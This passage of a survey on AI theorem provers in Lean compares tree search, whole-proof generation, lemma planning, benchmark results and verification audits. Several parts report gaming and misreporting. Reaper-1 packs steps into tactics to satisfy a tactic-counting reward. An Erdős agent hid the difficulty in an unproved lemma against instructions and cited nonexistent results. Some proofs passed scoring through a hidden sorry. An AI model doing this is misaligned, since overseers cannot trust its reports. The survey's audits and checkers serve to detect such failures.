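Running sixteen times as many passes solved seven more problems. With Reap's settings, a search of 512 passes samples up to 18 tactics for the original theorem, and a search of 8,192 passes samples up to 72. But 32 attempts at 512 passes already allow 576 samples, so new tactics for the theorem are no longer scarce.

### Fewer steps, longer tactics

A reward that penalizes each tactic favors proofs that fit more steps into each one. Lean allows this because the combinator `<;>` applies a second tactic to every goal the first one leaves, and a `have` tactic can contain the whole proof of an intermediate claim.

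The effect appears late in Reaper-1's training. Between the fourth and fifth stages, the median tactic in its proofs grew from 23 characters to 66, and the share containing `<;>` rose from 4.5% to 23.9%. The table compares three versions of the model. Proof lengths are averages over the 151 problems that all three solved, while the other columns cover the whole test. Lean time is the total running time of all tactics, many of which ran in parallel.

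| Version | Solved | Tactics per proof | Tactics run in Lean | Lean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 62.3% | 21.7 | 24.6 million | 699 hours |
| After stage 4 | 78.3% | 11.2 | 18.0 million | 1,067 hours |
| After stage 5 | 79.9% | 5.2 | 6.0 million | 805 hours |

The final model runs about a quarter as many tactics as the first, but Lean takes longer to run them. Part of the drop in proof length comes from packing more work into each tactic, which a critic that counts tactics can't distinguish from a simpler argument. Some proofs do become simpler. For the theorem that the sum of the first n cubes equals the square of the sum of the first n numbers, the stage 4 proof takes more than 70 lines of repeated simplification, while the stage 5 proof takes about 20 and applies the induction hypothesis almost immediately.

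In Lean, HTPS partly guarded against this by training preferentially on the proofs that took the least processor time. *Reap* suggests adding running time or the length of the generated text to the cost in future versions.

### Tree search against best-first search

Reaper-1 solved 77.0% of the problems, making up to 32 attempts at each. With 512 passes per attempt and six tactics per pass, Reaper-1 could sample about 98,000 tactics per problem. BFS-Prover solved 66.6% with up to 154,000. Reaper-1 therefore looks more efficient, but one of its tactics may replace several ordinary ones, and the provers also differ in training, Lean version and access to retrieved lemmas. BFS-Prover-V2's 7-billion-parameter model scored higher than Reaper-1, at 82.4%, though over several sets of searches.

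Neither NanoProof nor Reap has a published comparison with best-first search using the same model and budget. Kripner and Straka call it an open question whether BFS-Prover's result would hold for a search that works on goals separately and has a trained critic. Both groups have released their models and search code, so anyone with a few GPUs can run the comparison.

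## Aristotle and the move from single tactics to lemmas and whole proofs

Reaper-1 learned to pack several steps into one tactic, but other provers are designed to have the model write several tactics, a lemma or an entire proof before the search program makes its next decision. A model that writes more at a time can follow a plan, and the prover needs fewer exchanges with Lean. But if the model wrongly predicts which goals remain after a tactic, the rest of its text may deal with goals that don't exist.

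### DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5: resuming after the first error

Xin, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5*, combined whole-proof generation with tree search. Their 7-billion-parameter model writes a complete proof, and Lean checks it. If the proof fails, the prover keeps the part that worked:

1. Cut the proof at the first error.
2. Add the tactics before the cut to the search tree, with a node for each.
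3. Choose a node to continue from, which need not be the last one.
4. Give the model the proof up to that node, with Lean's proof state added as a comment, and let it write the rest.

Suppose the model generates `induction k`, `exact h` and `exact k_ih` to prove n + k ≤ m + k, omitting the rewrite. Lean accepts the first two tactics and rejects the third. The model then receives the actual step case, n + (k + 1) ≤ m + (k + 1), and can add the missing tactic.

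The search has no critic. A pass earns a reward of 1 if it adds at least one new node to the tree and 0 if it doesn't. New states become harder to find as the tree grows, so old rewards make a branch look better than it now is. The search therefore gives recent rewards more weight. After $N$ passes through a branch with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_N$, the branch's value is

$$Q = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{N} \gamma^{N-t} R_t}{\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^{t}}, \qquad \gamma = 0.99,$$

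plus a bonus for branches that the search has rarely tried. A reward from 100 passes ago counts about a third as much as the latest one. This moves the search away from branches that have stopped producing anything new. It doesn't favour states that are closer to a proof, and the useless `apply le_of_lt` earns the same reward as `induction k`.

The table shows the percentage of miniF2F test problems solved with two budgets, counted in calls to the model.

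| Version | 25,600 calls per problem | 102,400 calls per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Independent whole proofs, no search | 58.4% | 60.2% |
| Search without the reward for new states | 58.2% | 61.1% |
| Search with old and new rewards weighted equally | 58.6% | 60.7% |
| Search without the proof state as a comment | 58.4% | 61.1% |
| Full search | 59.6% | 62.7% |

At the larger budget, the full search solved about six more problems than generating independent proofs. Removing any one component lost four or five of those six, though single runs can easily differ by a few problems. With 3,200 calls, search made almost no difference (55.0% against 54.9%). Writing a fresh proof seems to work about as well as repairing an old one until the model has tried the more obvious approaches.

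### Long reasoning in place of search

DeepSeek's next prover dropped tree search. Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, trained a 671-billion-parameter model to plan in ordinary language and then write the whole proof. The model can try an approach and abandon it as it writes, which partly replaces search, but it gets no feedback from Lean along the way.

Few examples of such reasoning existed for Lean. To create them, Ren and colleagues had a general model, DeepSeek-V3, reason through each problem and write a Lean outline, a series of `have` statements with `sorry` in place of each proof. A 7-billion-parameter prover then tried to prove each statement, using the earlier ones as hypotheses. When it could prove every statement but couldn't solve the problem whole, the researchers joined the proofs into a complete one and put DeepSeek-V3's reasoning in front of it. This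 produced only a few hundred examples, but they were enough to start reinforcement learning, in which a proof received a reward of 1 if Lean accepted it and 0 otherwise. Early in training, the model also lost reward if its proof left out lemmas from its plan.

The same model can also write proofs without reasoning first. These are its results on the miniF2F test problems:

| Proofs per problem | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
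|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.5% | 61.9% |
| 32 | 73.8% | 82.4% |
| 1,024 | 76.7% | 86.6% |
| 8,192 | 78.3% | 88.9% |

Answers with reasoning averaged 6,752 tokens and those without averaged 762, but reasoning still solves more problems for the same number of tokens. With 32 attempts per problem, the reasoning mode uses about 216,000 tokens per problem and solves 82.4% of them. Without reasoning, 1,024 attempts use about 780,000 tokens and solve 76.7%. The last stage of reinforcement learning trained the reasoning mode, which gives it some advantage. As with Lean-STaR's thoughts, the gain from reasoning grows with the number of attempts.

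Kimina-Prover-Preview, a 72-billion-parameter model, appeared at about the same time. Ren and colleagues report that its developers made their training examples in the opposite direction, starting from finished formal proofs and their informal counterparts and having a general model reconstruct the reasoning that connects them. According to *Prover Agent* (2025), Kimina's reinforcement learning, like DeepSeek's, rewarded correct proofs and penalised inconsistency.

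Goedel-Prover-V2 again uses some of Lean's feedback. When a proof fails, the model reads the error messages and revises the proof. *Gödel's Poetry* (2025) reports that self-correction raised the 32-billion-parameter version from 88.1% to 90.4% on miniF2F with 32 attempts, or about six more problems. The model also trained on increasingly difficult synthetic problems. Its developers averaged the weights of several models to limit the loss of variety that training causes.

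### Aristotle: several tactics in one action

Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, still searches a tree of proof states, but each action can contain more than one tactic. An action is a piece of Lean text, which may include comments in ordinary language. In the induction example, a single action could explain the plan, run `induction k` and close the base case, leaving only the step case to prove.

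Before writing an action, the model reasons privately for as long as the goal seems to need. It can't read this reasoning later in the proof, but its input includes all earlier actions on the path, along with their comments. Harmonic found that including this history made the model go in circles less. The developers had to enforce comments early in training. Later the model wrote them almost everywhere, even though it was rewarded only for successful proofs, which suggests that comments help.

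When an action leaves several goals and none contains a metavariable, Aristotle makes each goal a separate state. If any goal contains a metavariable, Aristotle keeps them all in one state. This is stricter than the rule in HyperTree Proof Search (HTPS). If the goals were 2 ≤ ?z, ?z ≤ 5 and a third, unrelated one, HTPS would split off the third, while Aristotle would keep all three together. Like DeepHOL, Aristotle also merges duplicates. It treats states as duplicates if they have the same goal, hypotheses and variable names.

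### Choosing the action and then the hardest goal

Aristotle chooses actions with a variant of HTPS's rule but calculates the prior differently. HTPS uses the probability of an action's text, which underrates an action that can be written in many ways, because each wording gets only part of the total probability. Aristotle instead samples a set of actions and counts how many have the same effect. If three of ten samples close the goal, one each with `exact h`, `assumption` and `simpa using h`, they count as one action with a prior of 0.3.

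When an action leaves several states, Aristotle next searches the one whose value could be lowest. Suppose state A has an estimated value of 0.6, give or take 0.3, and state B has 0.5, give or take 0.1. Aristotle works on A, even though B has the lower estimate, because A's range extends down to 0.3 and B's only to 0.4.

Like AlphaProof, Aristotle looks for disproofs. Each state with a single goal has an extra branch for the goal's negation, and proving the negation removes the state from the search. This method found four false exercises in a real analysis textbook that Terence Tao had written in Lean.

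These disproofs also help train the value function. Unlike the critics of LeanProgress and Reap, it learns from dead ends as well: states that are near a proof but that the search disproved or failed to prove after a lot of effort.

### Lemmas drafted in ordinary language

For harder problems, Aristotle drafts lemmas before it searches:

1. A language model writes an informal proof of the theorem.
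2. It reorganises the proof into a series of lemmas, each with a very short proof.
3. It translates the statements of the lemmas into Lean and corrects any that Lean rejects.
4. The search tries to prove the lemmas, then the theorem, and can use every lemma proved so far.

If the theorem remains unproved, the model receives the list with each lemma marked as proved or unproved. It keeps the proved ones and writes new ones, either to break the steps down further or to try a different strategy. BFS-Prover-V2's planner follows a similar cycle, but writes its lemmas directly in Lean.

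The informal proofs usually contain gaps, and the model mistranslates some lemmas, but the process can still succeed. In an example Harmonic gives from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, an informal proof confused a sequence that decreases at some point with one that decreases at every step. The idea behind the proof was still good, and Aristotle repaired the mistake while formalising the argument.

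Between rounds, Aristotle can retrain on its own attempts to prove the theorem and its lemmas. It can use the lemmas it proves directly in the final proof, whereas AlphaProof's variants might contribute nothing to the final proof. Harmonic reports that the retrained model solved difficult problems that the original model could not solve with the same search budget.

### Five of six problems at the 2025 Olympiad

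*Aristotle* reports formally verified solutions to five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad. Full marks on five were enough for a gold medal. A separate solver outside Lean handled the geometry problem, and Lean search and lemmas solved the other four. People translated the problem statements by hand. For problems that asked for an answer, a language model with programming tools proposed candidates.

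Some of the proofs depend on ideas that don't appear in the problem statements. For a problem about functions on the positive integers, Aristotle defined the set of primes p with f(p) > 1 and built several lemmas on it. For a problem about a two-player game, it introduced the function $k\sqrt{2}/(2k-1)$, which is useful throughout the argument.

The Olympiad run used a model with more than 200 billion parameters, many parallel copies of the lemma process, repeated revisions and retraining, so we can't tell from the result how much the search itself contributed. ByteDance's Seed-Prover, which writes a whole proof and then revises it until Lean accepts it, also reached a gold-medal score that year with formal solutions.

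### LEAP: a graph of goals for a general model

Aristotle and the DeepSeek provers use models trained to write Lean proofs. *LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro without such training and builds a program around it.

For each goal, LEAP first tries a direct proof. Gemini writes an informal argument, translates it into Lean, and revises it when Lean reports errors. If that fails, Gemini writes a plan and turns it into a Lean sketch, which proves the goal from new lemmas. Only the lemmas may contain `sorry`, so Lean can confirm that the goal follows from them. A language model then reviews the plan, and LEAP treats each lemma as a new goal.

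LEAP stores all of this in a graph that has the AND-OR structure from the first section, with plans in place of tactics and lemmas in place of subgoals. If two plans need the same lemma, they share one node. LEAP rejects any plan that would make a lemma depend on the goal it is meant to help prove. It can also add lemmas that the current plan doesn't need, in case a later plan needs them. The search goes as deep as it can and backtracks when a plan fails.

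Kung and colleagues tested LEAP on Lean-IMO-Bench, their collection of 60 olympiad problems whose statements experts formalised by hand. They allowed LEAP two full runs on each problem.

| Method | Basic problems solved, of 30 | Advanced problems solved, of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, 128 separate proofs | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini, one proof with up to 20 revisions | 11 | not reported |
| LEAP without shared lemmas | 22 | 12 |
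| LEAP | 25 | 17 |

LEAP solved 42 of the 60 problems, or 70%. Kung and colleagues describe this as a rise from under 10%, which is consistent with the success rate of about 2% for Gemini's individual proofs. Gemini alone reaches 12% if a problem counts as solved when any of the 128 proofs worked. The improvement is large by either measure, but a LEAP run also makes many calls to the model.

Lean's error messages greatly help a model that can use them. Revising one proof worked better than generating 128 proofs without revision. Goedel-Prover-V2 was trained in self-correction but did slightly worse in the same test, solving two problems instead of three. Kung and colleagues conclude that repairing a proof over many rounds takes general skills, such as keeping track of a long context, as well as knowledge of Lean.

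Sharing lemmas raised the number of solved problems by eight. This is among the field's cleaner measurements of the effect of search structure, because the model and the rest of the procedure stayed the same. LEAP solved every algebra and number theory problem, but only two of the eight advanced combinatorics problems and two of the 14 geometry problems. Geometry is awkward to express in Lean.

The evidence for the reviewer comes from one problem, which LEAP proved within two runs with the reviewer and failed to prove in eight runs without it. In a failed run, Gemini kept repeating the same two steps: it unfolded the definitions in a goal to get a lemma, then folded them back to get another lemma identical to the original goal. Comparing the text of the two goals would have caught that loop. A reviewer is more useful when a lemma restates the goal in other words, or is true but no easier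 to prove.

LEAP also proved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam Competition, an undergraduate contest where the best human score was 110 out of 120 and the median was 2. Gemini on its own solved none of them in 128 attempts. But Numina-Lean-Agent, a coding agent that doesn't keep an explicit graph, also solved all 12, so the graph isn't essential for problems of this difficulty. LEAP's runs took 822 minutes in total and Numina's took 3,889, though the two systems used different models and settings.

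### Nine open Erdős problems

Competition problems have known solutions, but in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) ran an agent on 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős and his collaborators. These were all the open Erdős problems that had a suitable statement in a public Lean collection. The agent solved nine, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each, not counting the money spent on the 344 it failed to solve.

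One of the nine, from 1970, asks for an infinite set of positive integers in which no element divides the sum of two larger ones. The set must also stay fairly dense, with at least a constant times √N elements up to every large N. The agent built it from widely spaced blocks:

- Each block has its own odd prime, which divides every number in that block. Numbers in later blocks leave a remainder of 1.
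- Suppose a is in one block, and b or c is in a later one. Then b + c leaves a remainder of 1 or 2 when divided by the prime of a's block, so a can't divide it.
- If all three are in the same block, they are within 10% of each other. Since b and c are larger than a, their sum lies strictly between 2a and 3a, and again a can't divide it.

The proof that the agent found by search is correct, but it does more work in the last case than the argument above, because it chooses blocks that contain no three evenly spaced numbers, which isn't necessary.

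The agent runs ten copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which edit Lean proofs whose gaps are marked with `sorry`. They can send a gap to AlphaProof, which returns a proof, a disproof or neither. Unfinished proofs go into a shared database, where a cheaper model compares them seven at a time for plausibility, clarity and originality. The agent turns these comparisons into ratings like those used in chess. The copies continue from highly rated proofs, with some preference for neglected ones, so the search again uses a ranked queue, this time of plans for whole proofs.

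Tsoukalas and colleagues then tried a far simpler agent on the nine solved problems. Each copy of Gemini edits its own file, reads Lean's errors and leaves notes for its next session. The simpler agent doesn't use AlphaProof, ratings or a shared database, but it also solved all nine problems. The full agent cost between a half and a fifth as much on two of the hardest problems, and about twice as much on most of the others.

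The comparison favours the full agent because it includes only the nine problems that agent had already solved, although the simple agent did get 100 attempts at each. Nobody has run the simple agent on the other 344 problems, where it might have solved some that the full agent missed.

Structure clearly couldn't replace a strong model. The simple agent solved none of the nine problems with two smaller versions of Gemini, and one of these versions still solved none when combined with AlphaProof. AlphaProof alone also solved none, although it ran in its cheaper mode, without training on variants. With a strong enough model, structured search mainly saved money on the hardest problems. Even the simple agent has some structure, since its file keeps proved lemmas and marks the remaining gaps.

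LEAP later proved the same nine with the same version of Gemini and without access to the existing proofs, so at least three ways of organising the work were sufficient. But LEAP solved more olympiad problems with its graph than with its tree, and those problems had not been selected for being solvable. There is therefore stronger evidence for the benefit of sharing lemmas than for that of rating and recombining unfinished proofs.

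With all of these methods, the model can still avoid the hard part of a proof. In a sample of failures, the Erdős agent often put the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the theorem, even when its instructions forbade this. Other times it relied on "known results" that do not exist. Lean accepts such a sketch as a valid reduction, just as it accepts `apply le_of_lt`.

Another approach is to find a proof informally and then formalise it in Lean. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that in January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several Erdős problems, which Aristotle then formalised. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes an agent system that formalised seven theorems from two research papers by proving 258 lemmas and theorems. On 1 August, OpenAI released its Astra model's results on ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science,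 with a Lean certificate for each.

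## How the systems compare on competition problems

Provers that work on research questions rarely attempt the same theorems, so their results are hard to compare. Competition problems allow a rough comparison, and researchers have tested provers on the miniF2F benchmark since 2021.

Two of the latest results come from models that write whole proofs. *OProver* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to repair failed proofs with the help of Lean's error messages and accepted proofs of similar statements. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026) gave plans found by a tree search to an existing 8-billion-parameter model, Goedel-Prover-V2, without changing the model.

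### miniF2F from 2021 to 2026

All scores below are for the 244 test problems. A pooled score counts a problem as solved if the system solved it with any of several search settings.

| Year | Prover | Proof assistant | Kind | Budget per problem | Counted as | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Search over 17 fixed tactics | Lean 3 | symbolic | 1 search, 128 expansions | pass@1 | 18.0% |
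| 2022 | Sledgehammer | Isabelle | symbolic | 1 call | pass@1 | 10.4% |
| 2022 | Thor | Isabelle | step prover with hammer | 1 search | pass@1 | 29.9% |
| 2022 | GPT-f, expert iteration | Lean 3 | step prover | 64 searches | pass@64 | 36.6% |
| 2022 | Evariste | Lean 3 | step prover | 64 searches | pass@64 | 41.0% |
| 2024 | DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | Lean 4 | whole proofs, tree search | 102,400 model calls | one setting | 62.7% |
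| 2024 | InternLM2.5-StepProver | Lean 4 | step prover | 256 searches | pooled, two search orders | 65.9% |
| 2024 | HunyuanProver | Lean 4 | step prover | 600 searches | pass@600 | 68.4% |
| 2025 | BFS-Prover | Lean 4 | step prover | 2,048 searches | pass@2048 | 70.83% |
| 2025 | BFS-Prover | Lean 4 | step prover | several sets of searches | pooled | 72.95% |
| 2025 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | Lean 4 | whole proofs | 8,192 proofs | pass@8192 | 88.9% |
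| 2025 | Goedel-Prover-V2, 32 billion | Lean 4 | whole proofs, repair | 32 attempts | pass@32 | 90.4% |
| 2025 | BFS-Prover-V2 with planner | Lean 4 | step prover, lemmas | not reported | pooled | 95.08% |
| 2026 | ViaLean | Lean 4 | symbolic | 1 attempt | pass@1 | 50.0% |
| 2026 | Reaper-1 | Lean 4 | step prover | 32 searches | pass@32 | 79.9% |
| 2026 | VERITAS with Claude Haiku 5.5 | Lean 4 | general model, tree search | 5 proofs, then up to 10 expansions | one run | 86.9% |
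| 2026 | Goedel-Prover-V2, 8 billion, with searched plans | Lean 4 | whole proofs, tree search | 256 proofs | pass@256 | 87.1% |
| 2026 | OProver | Lean 4 | whole proofs, repair | 32 chains of repairs | pass@32 | 93.3% |

The rise in scores since 2021 is far too large to be explained by how people count. But small differences near the top mean little. Each problem accounts for 0.4 points, so BFS-Prover-V2 and OProver are about four problems apart, and BFS-Prover-V2 has only 12 left to solve.

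### Unequal attempts and different versions of Lean

Each of OProver's 32 attempts can contain many proofs, because the model keeps revising. But OProver still scores well when every proof is counted, repairs included. Ma and colleagues report that it solved 87.5% of problems with 8 proofs per problem and 92.8% with 256, while the much larger DeepSeek-Prover-V2 needed 8,192 to reach 88.9%. OProver's figures are slightly optimistic, because they use whichever split between fresh attempts and repairs scored best on the test.

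Attempts are even harder to count when an agent can call Lean at any point, since one attempt may include any number of failed drafts. A participant in a January 2026 discussion among Lean users argued that the k in pass@k is no longer well defined for such systems. Cost or running time would be a fairer measure.

The same model can get different scores in different tests. With 32 proofs per problem and no repair, the smaller Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 79.4% in Ma and colleagues' tests and 82.4% in Vamshi and Yang's. The version of Lean and Mathlib can make a larger difference. Vamshi and Yang cite measurements by Gu and colleagues in which the 32-billion-parameter model solved 90% of miniF2F with older releases and 80% with newer ones. That ten-point drop is larger than most of the gaps between neighbouring scores in the table. Mathlib's maintainers rename lemmas and change tactics, so a model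 trained on older proofs probably writes steps that no longer work.

Vamshi and Yang avoided these problems by comparing methods with the same model, the same version of Lean and the same number of proofs. In their search, the model proposes the next step of a plan in English, four candidates at a time, and then writes complete Lean proofs that follow the plan so far. The search runs for four rounds and can extend the more promising plans. These are averages over five runs:

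| Model | Proofs per problem | Independent proofs | Proofs from searched plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover, 7 billion | 64 | 65.1% | 66.9% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 7 billion | 256 | 78.2% | 82.6% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 8 billion | 256 | 84.7% | 87.1% |

The search added about 2 to 4 points, less than the difference between one model and the next. It scores each step by adding a critic's rating to the share of the resulting proof attempts that Lean accepts. With the rating alone, Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 81.6% of the problems with 32 attempts, slightly less than the 82.4% it solved with independent attempts. Adding the share of accepted proofs raised the result to 84.2%. It's unclear why this helped, because that share stays at zero until Lean accepts a complete proof, and by then the prover has already solved the problem.

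### Published solutions

Most miniF2F problems come from contests whose solutions have been in print or online for years. A model's pretraining data may include informal solutions to these problems, or even Lean proofs. This is hard to rule out for a model trained on much of the web.

Some training data is even closer to the test. Evariste trained on the statements of miniF2F's validation problems, though this seems to have raised its score only slightly. OProver's training statements include problems mined from web pages and code repositories, and its retriever can look up accepted proofs of similar statements. With repair turned off, removing the retrieved proofs lowered its miniF2F score only from 88.4% to 87.9%. Looking up near-copies during the test therefore can't explain much of that score, but this experiment doesn't measure what the model memorised in training.

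Lixing Li tested how much models depend on familiar material by renaming everything in the Natural Number Game, a Lean tutorial on basic arithmetic. Models could then no longer recognise lemmas by name and had to work from the definitions and axioms they were given. Every model Li tested took longer after the renaming, which suggests that familiar names help models find proofs faster.

New problems offer better protection. In *Live Lean Triathlon*, Cao, Qiu and colleagues propose a benchmark that keeps adding problems, partly because provers complete fixed benchmarks quickly. A very recent contest serves the same purpose.

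### Statements that are wrong or too easy

Each problem in the miniF2F benchmark is written in both English and Lean, and the two versions don't always match. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) reports several kinds of mismatch. For example, some English versions give a wrong answer, and others omit an answer that the Lean statement includes.

One of its examples is a multiple-choice question from the 2021 AMC 12B, an American contest, which asks for the value of x if

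$$2 + \cfrac{1}{1 + \cfrac{1}{2 + \cfrac{2}{3 + x}}} = \frac{144}{53}.$$

If a Lean statement includes the answer, such as x = 3/4, the prover has less to do than a contestant, who has to find the number. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* therefore provides two corrected versions of the benchmark. In the simpler one, v2s, the English and Lean statements both include the answer. In the other, v2c, neither does, and the prover has to pick from the contest's options or supply the answer itself.

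Scores on v2c are therefore not comparable with those in the table, even for the same 244 problems. Faults in the original can also affect scores, since a missing hypothesis may make a problem impossible and a misstatement, like that of the 2001 Olympiad problem in the section on HyperTree Proof Search, can make one easier.

An English sentence in an Olympiad problem can have several reasonable translations into Lean, so formal statements of the same problem can differ even when none contains a mistake. Myers proposes rules for choosing between translations in *IMO Lean formalization conventions*, and complains that no documented public conventions existed. Without shared conventions, two teams can report solving the same Olympiad problem after proving different Lean theorems.

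### PutnamBench: from 7% to all 672 problems

PutnamBench, the set of undergraduate competition problems, is much harder than miniF2F, and the systems' scores differ more on it. The 2025 results below come from two Wizwand pages that compile benchmark scores, *Formal Theorem Proving on PutnamBench September 2025* and, for December, *Formal Theorem Proving on PutnamBench*. Aleph's results come from its developer, Logical Intelligence, in *Aleph prover* (2026) and an earlier version of the same page.

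| Date | Prover | Solved | Budget per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 671 billion | 7% | 1,024 proofs |
| September 2025 | Goedel-Prover-V2, 32 billion | 13% | 184 attempts with repair |
| September 2025 | Hilbert with gpt-oss-120b | 13% | not given |
| September 2025 | Hilbert with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | not given |
| December 2025 | AlphaProof | 56% | 500 TPU-days |
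| December 2025 | Seed-Prover 1.5 | 88% | 10 H20 GPU-days |
| January 2026 | Aleph | 99.4% | $68 on average |
| May 2026 | OProver | 11% | 32 chains of repairs |
| August 2026 | Aleph | 100% | $74 on average |

The miniF2F benchmark is now a poor measure of the strongest systems. OProver solves 93% of miniF2F but only 11% of PutnamBench, while Aleph solves every PutnamBench problem. Aleph also works much longer on each problem. Its average proof takes about six hours and uses 18 lemmas, and its most expensive proof cost $1,469. At Aleph's average cost per proof, all of PutnamBench costs about $50,000.

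Hilbert is an agent that pairs a general language model with a specialised prover. It solved 462 problems with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the general model and 88 with the open model gpt-oss-120b. The two runs may have differed in other ways, but the wide gap suggests that the general model matters a great deal.

The benchmark has also grown, from about 660 problems to 672. Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 580 of them. Wizwand reports this as 88%, using the older total, while Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Reaches State‑of‑the‑Art* reports it as 86%, using the newer one.

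### When Lean accepts a proof with a hole in it

Benchmarks count some solutions as correct even though they prove nothing. Vamshi and Yang print one that DeepSeek-Prover-V2's 7-billion-parameter model wrote for a 1997 Putnam problem. The problem is to prove that, for n ≥ 2, a tower of n twos and a tower of n − 1 twos leave the same remainder when divided by n. For n = 3, the towers are $2^{2^2} = 16$ and $2^2 = 4$, which both leave a remainder of 1.

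The Lean file looks like an ordinary induction. It proves the case n = 2, purports to prove the step from k to k + 1, and uses the result to derive the theorem. The only difficult part is the inductive step, where the file runs several automated tactics and then falls back on `apply?`.

`apply?` searches the library for lemmas that might fit the goal and lists them for the person writing the proof. If it finds no complete proof, it fills the gap with `sorryAx`, the axiom behind `sorry`, and Lean should then report that the proof is incomplete. Ren and colleagues had found a fault in Lean 4.9 that can suppress this report, and Vamshi and Yang found the same behaviour in Lean 4.15. When the report is suppressed, the benchmark's scoring program, which checks for errors and `sorry`, detects neither and records a success.

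The kernel has done its job correctly, because `sorryAx` is an axiom from which any statement follows. Listing the proof's axioms, as the Lean manual recommends, exposes the hole:

```
#print axioms putnam_1997_b5

'putnam_1997_b5' depends on axioms:
  [propext, sorryAx, Classical.choice, Quot.sound]
```

The other three are Lean's standard axioms. Vamshi and Yang ran this check on every proof that had compiled in their experiments. These are the results for the DeepSeek model on PutnamBench:

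| Method | Proofs per problem | Solved before the audit | Solved after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent proofs | 32 | 13 | 9 |
| Independent proofs | 128 | 18 | 10 |
| Searched plans | 32 | 27 | 16 |
| Searched plans | 128 | 44 | 25 |

Writing four times as many independent proofs solves one more problem, though without the audit it appears to solve five more. The search found more false solutions than independent sampling did, but also more real ones. With 128 proofs, the share of solutions that were false was about the same for both, at 43% and 44%. The search therefore produces more of whatever the model tends to write, and doesn't seem to cause the false solutions itself.

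The audit found no such proofs from Goedel-Prover-V2 or Kimina-Prover, and none from any of the three models on miniF2F. This is reassuring for the miniF2F table, though the audit did not cover most of the systems in it.

Listing a proof's axioms can't show whether it proves the right theorem. For example, the 1997 file defines a tower, and a prover that can edit the file could change that definition and prove something easier. A checker must therefore also compare the submitted statement and definitions with the originals. The company Axiom Math says it used SafeVerify, a tool for this purpose, on its Putnam proofs, according to *AxiomProver solves Putnam 2025* (Zhao, 2026). The *Lean AI formalization leaderboard*, a newer public benchmark of hard problems, automatically checks every submission with a similar tool called comparator.

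### Contests taken as they happened

Axiom Math's run on the 2025 Putnam Competition is among the best evidence that a prover can solve problems without having seen their solutions. The company received each half of the exam from an official proctor after that half had begun (Axiom, 2026). AxiomProver solved 8 of the 12 problems in Lean before the exam ended and the other four over the following days. LEAP and Numina-Lean-Agent also solved all 12, but their results came out later, when solutions were public.

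The proofs in Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* are long. The proof of the first problem has 652 lines and took 110 minutes and 7 million tokens to produce. The proof of the third has 1,333 lines and contains 78 theorems.

At the International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof formally solved three of the six problems in 2024, and Aristotle solved five in 2025. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI also each scored 35 of 42 points in 2025, but they wrote their proofs in ordinary language, and people marked them. Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that a language model from the Chinese company RedNote earned all 42 points in 2026.

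An Olympiad score and a set of Lean proofs measure different things, because human markers can give partial credit and judge whether a small gap matters, while Lean rejects any proof with a gap. AlphaProof and Aristotle also both relied on people to translate the problems into formal statements, which a solver that writes in ordinary language doesn't need.

### What symbolic tactics still do

A neural prover's solution often leaves the calculation to a symbolic tactic. BFS-Prover, for example, has a one-line proof of the 1964 Olympiad inequality that Polu and colleagues' prover also solved. For a triangle with sides a, b and c, let

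$$L = ab(a+b) + bc(b+c) + ca(c+a) - a^3 - b^3 - c^3.$$

Multiplied out, the claim is that L ≤ 3abc. Xin and colleagues print this proof:

```
nlinarith [sq_nonneg (a - b), sq_nonneg (b - c), sq_nonneg (c - a)]
```

The model chose the tactic and wrote the three hints, each of which says that a square is not negative. `nlinarith` then multiplies known inequalities together in pairs and looks for a combination that gives the claim. One that works is

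$$2(3abc - L) = (a+b-c)(a-b)^2 + (b+c-a)(b-c)^2 + (c+a-b)(c-a)^2.$$

The first factor of each product is positive because any two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. The second factor is one of the squares given as hints, so the right-hand side is not negative, which proves the inequality. The model only proposed squares that might be useful, and the tactic worked out the identity.

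In BFS-Prover's proof of the first problem from the 1959 Olympiad, the model supplies more of the idea. The problem is to show that 21n + 4 and 14n + 3 have no common factor greater than 1. The model provides the numbers −2 and 3, because

$$-2(21n+4) + 3(14n+3) = 1,$$

so any common factor would have to divide 1. The tactic `ring` only has to confirm the equation.

miniF2F counts both proofs the same as a thousand-line proof with dozens of lemmas. A score is therefore a poor measure of how much reasoning the model did. It also depends on how strong the tactics are, which is another reason to be careful when comparing results from different versions of Lean.

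### Beyond competitions

Now that PutnamBench is complete, developers have turned to problems that take professional mathematicians much longer to solve. The Lean leaderboard mostly uses known but difficult results whose statements need only Mathlib's existing definitions. AxiomProver ranks first on it, with 264 problems solved.

Users of other provers now publish new mathematics. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a broad set of new results in October 2026, with Lean versions of proofs. Axiom Math's *Selected publications* lists a sharper bound on how many starting values reach 1 in the Collatz problem, which AxiomProver found when asked to formalise and improve an existing theorem. While formalising a published proof about finite simple groups, Axiom's engineers found counterexamples to one of the proof's assertions. Other proofs of the theorem were unaffected, and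 the company's mathematicians developed a new one.

Some of these Lean proofs assume results from the literature that nobody has yet formalised. For those proofs, the kernel checks only that the new theorem follows from the assumed results, and a reader has to judge whether those results are correct and correctly stated.

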